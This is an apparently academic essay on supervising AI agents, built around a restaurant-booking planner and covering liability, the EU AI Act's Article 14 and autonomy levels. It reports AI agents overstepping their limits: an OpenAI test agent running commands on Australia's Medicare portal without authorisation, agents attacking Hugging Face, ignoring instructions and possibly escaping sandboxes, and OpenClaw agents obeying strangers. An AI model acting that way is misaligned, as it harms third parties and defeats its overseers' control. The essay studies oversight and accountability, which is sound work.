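AB 316 rules out the inference from "the system acted on its own" to "so we are not liable", which was never a good one, but it doesn't make any of the defendants automatically liable. Mr Okafor would still have to prove his case, for instance by showing negligence. The defendants could still argue that they didn't cause his loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The gap argument can therefore return as a dispute about whether anyone could have foreseen the loss.

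### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent did to a government website roughly what Anna's planner did to the restaurant's. OpenAI had asked it to research public medical spending in Australia as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It then read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

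Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and explained that "our models took actions we did not intend".

That statement attributes the actions to the models and denies any human intention behind them. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI could still be at fault, since people can be careless without intending harm. OpenAI chose to run an agent with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on a task that involved other people's websites, and didn't notice the breach for almost two months. To judge whether it was at fault, we would need to know what it could have expected in June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face made the danger obvious.

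Other parts of the story involve no gap, because people made the decisions. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September, by emailing an inbox where the public reports security problems. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't see the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another week. The agency had also left the weakness in its portal and failed to detect the intrusion, as the restaurant did in Mr Okafor's case.

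Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the Medicare breach to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and nobody suggested that the agent should explain itself. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks. So the company answered for the breach, in the sense of explaining it and apologizing.

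OpenAI has not answered for the breach in court. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the incident raised questions about whether the company had broken the law. In November, Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled partly with AI, reported that federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the breach was lawful. But Australia's main federal offence of unauthorized access to data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorized, and such a person would be difficult to find at OpenAI, so the responsibility gap looks real, at least in criminal law.

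The government now plans to narrow it. It accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident, including compulsory reporting of such breaches and possible changes to criminal law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027 to create a regulator that can impose penalties. One option, according to Head Topics, is a separate offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Prosecutors would then have to prove that a company's precautions were inadequate, rather than find a person who meant to break in.

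## What kind of oversight each view supports

Suppose Trattoria Lucia holds its 7.45 table only for customers who pay a deposit of $25 a head, and keeps the money if they cancel after Thursday noon. If they come, it takes the deposit off the bill, so paying wouldn't break Anna's limit of $50 a head. But she never mentioned a deposit, and she could lose $100. TableMate has her card details, and its planner has reached the payment page. People who disagree about what a planner is will tend to disagree about how to supervise it at this point.

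### Supervising a tool, a subordinate and a colleague

If the planner is a tool, safety depends on good design and a competent user. The maker of a circular saw fits a guard, and the user learns to keep her fingers away from the blade. TableMate could leave the payment command out of the scaffold, or have the scaffold hold every payment until Anna presses a button. Anna would have to learn what the planner tends to do and word her requests to suit, for example by adding "don't pay anything in advance".

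If the planner is a secondary agent, it should have limited authority, report what it has done and answer to a named person. Anna might let it commit up to $20, tell it to ask before committing more, and have it list every commitment in its final message. Somebody has to be available to answer its questions. If Anna is in a meeting while the last tables are being booked, the planner needs instructions on whether to ask Ben or miss the table.

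*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) works out a version of this arrangement without using Boyd's term. Before the agent starts, the principal writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. Afterwards she inspects the logs and revises the agenda. The paper's example is the head of a research group whose "Secretary Agent" handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. She would lose most of the benefit of having the agent if she approved each one, but if she only reviewed overall patterns, she might not notice that it had sent confidential information to a journalist.

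Baum and colleagues argue that delegating to an AI agent differs from delegating to a person, even though managers also set goals for people beforehand and review results later. A human subordinate learns the manager's wider reasons through training and from working in the organization. The manager can also ask whether the subordinate sees why a task matters and correct a misunderstanding. Neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so the principal has to make those reasons explicit in advance.

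They distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the next action, from distal reasons, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly while ignoring the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the planner could keep to Anna's price limit but ignore her doubt that all her guests will come. Ben, who heard her mention this doubt at lunch, would hesitate to pay a deposit she might lose.

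Anna can't list every such case, and she didn't think of deposits. A general condition, such as "ask before spending money or doing anything that can't be undone", would still cover the deposit. But it works only if the model recognizes that a button marked "Secure your table" takes a payment, so she would be wise to have the guard in the scaffold as well.

If the planner is a primary agent, Anna could treat it more like Ben. She would explain what the dinner was for, let it decide about the deposit and expect it to give reasons afterwards. It would also have duties to other people, such as not holding a table it expected nobody to use, and Anna would owe it an answer if it objected to a request.

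Being a primary agent wouldn't settle whether the planner also has claims of its own. Ben has a claim to rest and privacy because his life can go well or badly for him, and the ability to judge goals doesn't guarantee that a planner has such a life. The primary-agent view also doesn't justify less supervision, because an agent that can reconsider its final goals might decide against Anna's. Most employers limit what a new clerk can spend, even though the clerk is a primary agent.

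### Where the views differ and where the risk decides

The three views lead to different practices in several situations.

| Situation | Tool | Secondary agent | Primary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant asks for a deposit | The scaffold blocks the payment or asks Anna to confirm it | The planner pays if it has the authority, and otherwise asks a named person | The planner decides and gives its reasons |
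| The planner explains a choice | Engineers use the text to look for faults | The superior checks the report against the log | Anna considers whether the reasons were good |
| The planner declines a request | Engineers find out whether a guard worked or something broke | The superior decides what happens next | Anna answers the objection |
| The planner makes a bad payment | TableMate repairs the design | The superior narrows its authority or rewrites its instructions | Anna asks it to account for the payment and may blame it |

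A planner's written reasons sometimes omit what led to its choice, so a supervisor should check them against the log, whichever view of agency is right. She might widen the planner's authority after fifty good bookings, as she would a clerk's. If TableMate then replaces the model, the old limit should return until the new model has been tested, because a different system made those bookings.

The views agree on other measures, such as spending caps. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent connected to a bank account to make purchases easier could also drain the account. A spending cap limits the loss whether a tool malfunctioned, a subordinate exceeded its authority or a full agent made a bad decision. Companies also cap spending on their employees' cards, which doesn't imply that the employees aren't agents.

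How much Anna could lose can also settle whether to ask her. On any of the three views, it would be silly to interrupt her meeting over a refundable $2 deposit, and reckless to pay a non-refundable $2,000 without asking. The views differ on the $100 deposit because Anna could afford to lose it and might also mind losing the table.

### Boyd on the person in the loop

Boyd's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis starts by distinguishing systems with a "human in the loop" from systems that a user can set and forget. The pilot of a Predator drone watches live data and decides when to fire. Nobody makes that decision for an autonomous weapon instructed to kill anyone armed within a given area. Boyd compares ChatGPT to the drone, because a person reads its restaurant suggestions and decides what to do with them. He compares AutoGPT, which may book a table itself, to a swarm of autonomous weapons. The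 comparison exaggerates the stakes of a dinner reservation, but it identifies what matters for oversight, which is whether a person decides anything between the instruction and its effect.

Boyd writes that the matter is urgent because "for every agent there is a patient", a person or thing that the agent acts on. Anna would be the patient if she lost her deposit, but she could have set a limit. Mr Okafor, whose table the planner took in the earlier example, had no say in the planner's instructions. A confirmation button for Anna wouldn't have protected him if she had pressed it. Oversight therefore has to include the interests of people who never chose to use the planner and give them somebody to complain to. Boyd notes that even the worst bureaucracy offers a slim hope of reaching the human being behind the desk, and he fears that AI agents will remove that hope.

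Boyd also worries about who gives the instructions. An Uber driver already follows instructions on her phone about which passengers to collect and which route to drive, and he expects AI agents to put many more workers in her position. He calls for "subsidiary, localized, even personal ownership and management" of AI agents, and thinks it would be far from enough for a few people to run the machines while ethicists ask for transparency.

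The word "subsidiary" suggests subsidiarity, the principle in Catholic social teaching that decisions belong at the most local level able to make them. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a group of scholars working at the Vatican's invitation, also draws on this principle. It treats AI as a tool that should support responsible human action.

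If Anna owned and ran her planner, no booking company could tell it to prefer restaurants that pay commission. But it would still have the tendencies its model acquired in training, and she would lose TableMate's ability to spot a fault that appears across thousands of bookings. The OpenClaw agents described earlier each had an owner but still did what strangers asked. Personal ownership therefore does more to settle whose goals a planner should serve than to ensure it serves them well. It also helps Mr Okafor only if owners have duties to other people.

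In his 2026 document for the AI ethics council, Boyd also raises a worry about human supervisors, using the example of Maven, an American military system that identifies targets. A human chose to fire each missile, but Boyd cites news reports suggesting that the operator had far too little time to check the system's information or how the system interpreted it. He concludes that the design reduces the person in the loop to a "button-pusher" and leaves the judgement of acceptable risk to the algorithm.

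His evidence about Maven is second-hand, but the problem doesn't depend on it. If the Secretary Agent handled forty items an hour and its principal had to approve each one, she would have 90 seconds per item and no time for anything else. She would soon approve messages without reading them, while her colleagues assumed she had checked them. Anna is likely to give more thought to one question about $100 than to a request for approval at each of the seven steps of her booking.

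### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and her three co-authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They want developers to stop short of full autonomy. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by how much the model controls what a program does. The examples in the last column apply these levels to restaurant bookings.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
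|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | It writes a description of Trattoria Lucia for a website |
| Router | Which of the available paths the program takes | It sorts messages into bookings and complaints |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what inputs | It enters "four people, 7.45" in a booking form |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | It tries a second restaurant when the first has no suitable table |
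| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program for getting tables |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance, but so do risks to safety, privacy and security. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could get around such limits in ways nobody foresaw. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and concluded that people should always keep some control.

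It also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence for keeping them in charge of software whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

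Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on whether planners are agents. They doubt that AI systems have the mental states philosophers associate with agency, so they prefer to discuss autonomy. Someone who thought planners were primary agents could still accept their account of the risks.

The main objection Mitchell and colleagues consider is that full autonomy may be worth its risks. Supporters of full autonomy say it could help us understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Some also expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to be fully autonomous and think it could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should remain under some human control. This answers the objection only if a partly controlled system could provide most of these benefits,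 which they don't show.

It is also unclear where full autonomy begins. The paper defines it as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". AutoGPT could write and run programs in 2023, and coding agents now do so routinely. If running new code is enough, companies have been selling fully autonomous agents for years. These agents might instead count as semi-autonomous because they run inside a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access, but that depends on whether the sandbox actually contains them. The attack on Hugging Face showed that developers can be wrong about whether it does.

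### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, quote its main demands. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people in charge to:

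- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state

Providers must also enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this approach doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and they question whether requiring awareness is enough. Boyd's button-pusher shows why it might not be, since an operator can know that she is inclined to trust the machine and still have no time to check it.

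Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the classification depends on an agent's field of use, not its architecture. A planner sold only for booking tables would fall outside Article 14, but the same model and scaffold could fall within it if Trattoria Lucia used them to screen applicants for a waiter's job. Transparency duties still apply to other agents. If Anna's planner telephoned the restaurant, the manager should be told that she was talking to a machine.

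General-purpose planners are harder to classify because their users decide what they are for. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. Under the draft, a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

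The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA reports that the rules for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 fits AI agents badly because it relies on people being able to follow a system's behaviour as it happens and stop or reverse it. A shutdown triggered by specific events works only if somebody has foreseen them. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and stopping Anna's planner after it has paid a non-refundable deposit won't bring back her money.

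Gardhouse and colleagues also read the Act as leaving a gap between providers and deployers, the latter being the people and organizations that use a system. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for deployers. Deployers must put competent people in charge, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks appear, but on this reading they don't have to implement the other measures that providers specify.

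These rules combine two of the models of supervision. The design requirements suit a tool, while the duty to assign a competent person with authority over the system resembles giving a secondary agent a named superior. Baum and colleagues think that setting an agenda before a run, with conditions for handing matters back, is arguably in line with Article 14. If they are right, effective oversight doesn't require approving every step. The oversight rules give the system no duties or claims of its own, so nothing in them is specific to the primary-agent view.

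### Whether the word "agent" misleads regulators

Some critics think regulators should stop describing planners in human terms. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven official and industry frameworks with developers' technical documents and found that many of the frameworks described AI agents as reasoning, deciding or learning. They argue that a regulator who accepts this description will try to govern the system's supposed judgement instead of the developer's choices about tools, data access and permissions.

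Osmond and Jego use the example of a warning from Britain's data protection regulator that an agent might have access to more personal data than it needs. They would blame a developer who failed to restrict that access, and would presumably say the same about Anna's deposit. A regulator should ask who connected the planner to her card and why no limit applied before asking whether the planner made a good decision.

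They also object to treating autonomy as a matter of levels, as the AI Act's definition of an AI system does. In their view, the important change comes when software puts a model in a loop and runs its commands without a person confirming them. An advanced model that only writes text has no agency in this sense, while a smaller model that can change a live database has a good deal. This is a useful warning about Mitchell and colleagues' scale, since a multi-step agent with Anna's bank card could do more harm than a fully autonomous one confined to an isolated computer. But a yes-or-no test would leave out other information that regulators need, such as the range of tasks a system can do, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile records.

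Osmond and Jego go too far when they claim that an agent's system prompt and permissions strictly limit its behaviour. A permission can block a command, but a prompt only influences what the model writes, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored clear instructions. Avoiding human terms is also harder than the critics suggest, since their own definition describes a system that pursues goals, perceives its context, plans and adapts.

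The opposite danger is that someone who hears only that a planner is "just a tool" will assume that a person is using it at every step. Gardhouse and colleagues don't make this argument about the word "tool", but it is supported by their claim that AI agents undermine rules written for static products whose effects always pass through human users.

Gardhouse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees large discounts when they asked. A later version, running a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the original failure was not a single wrong output. Someone checking Claude's answers one at a time could easily have missed how the losses built up, and nobody was approving each sale.

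Both sides can accept a more specific description. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the command the software runs. Regulators could require companies to list the commands a planner can run without confirmation and the largest loss each could cause. TableMate's list would have to include "pay a deposit from the customer's card", whether its advertisements called the planner an agent or a tool.
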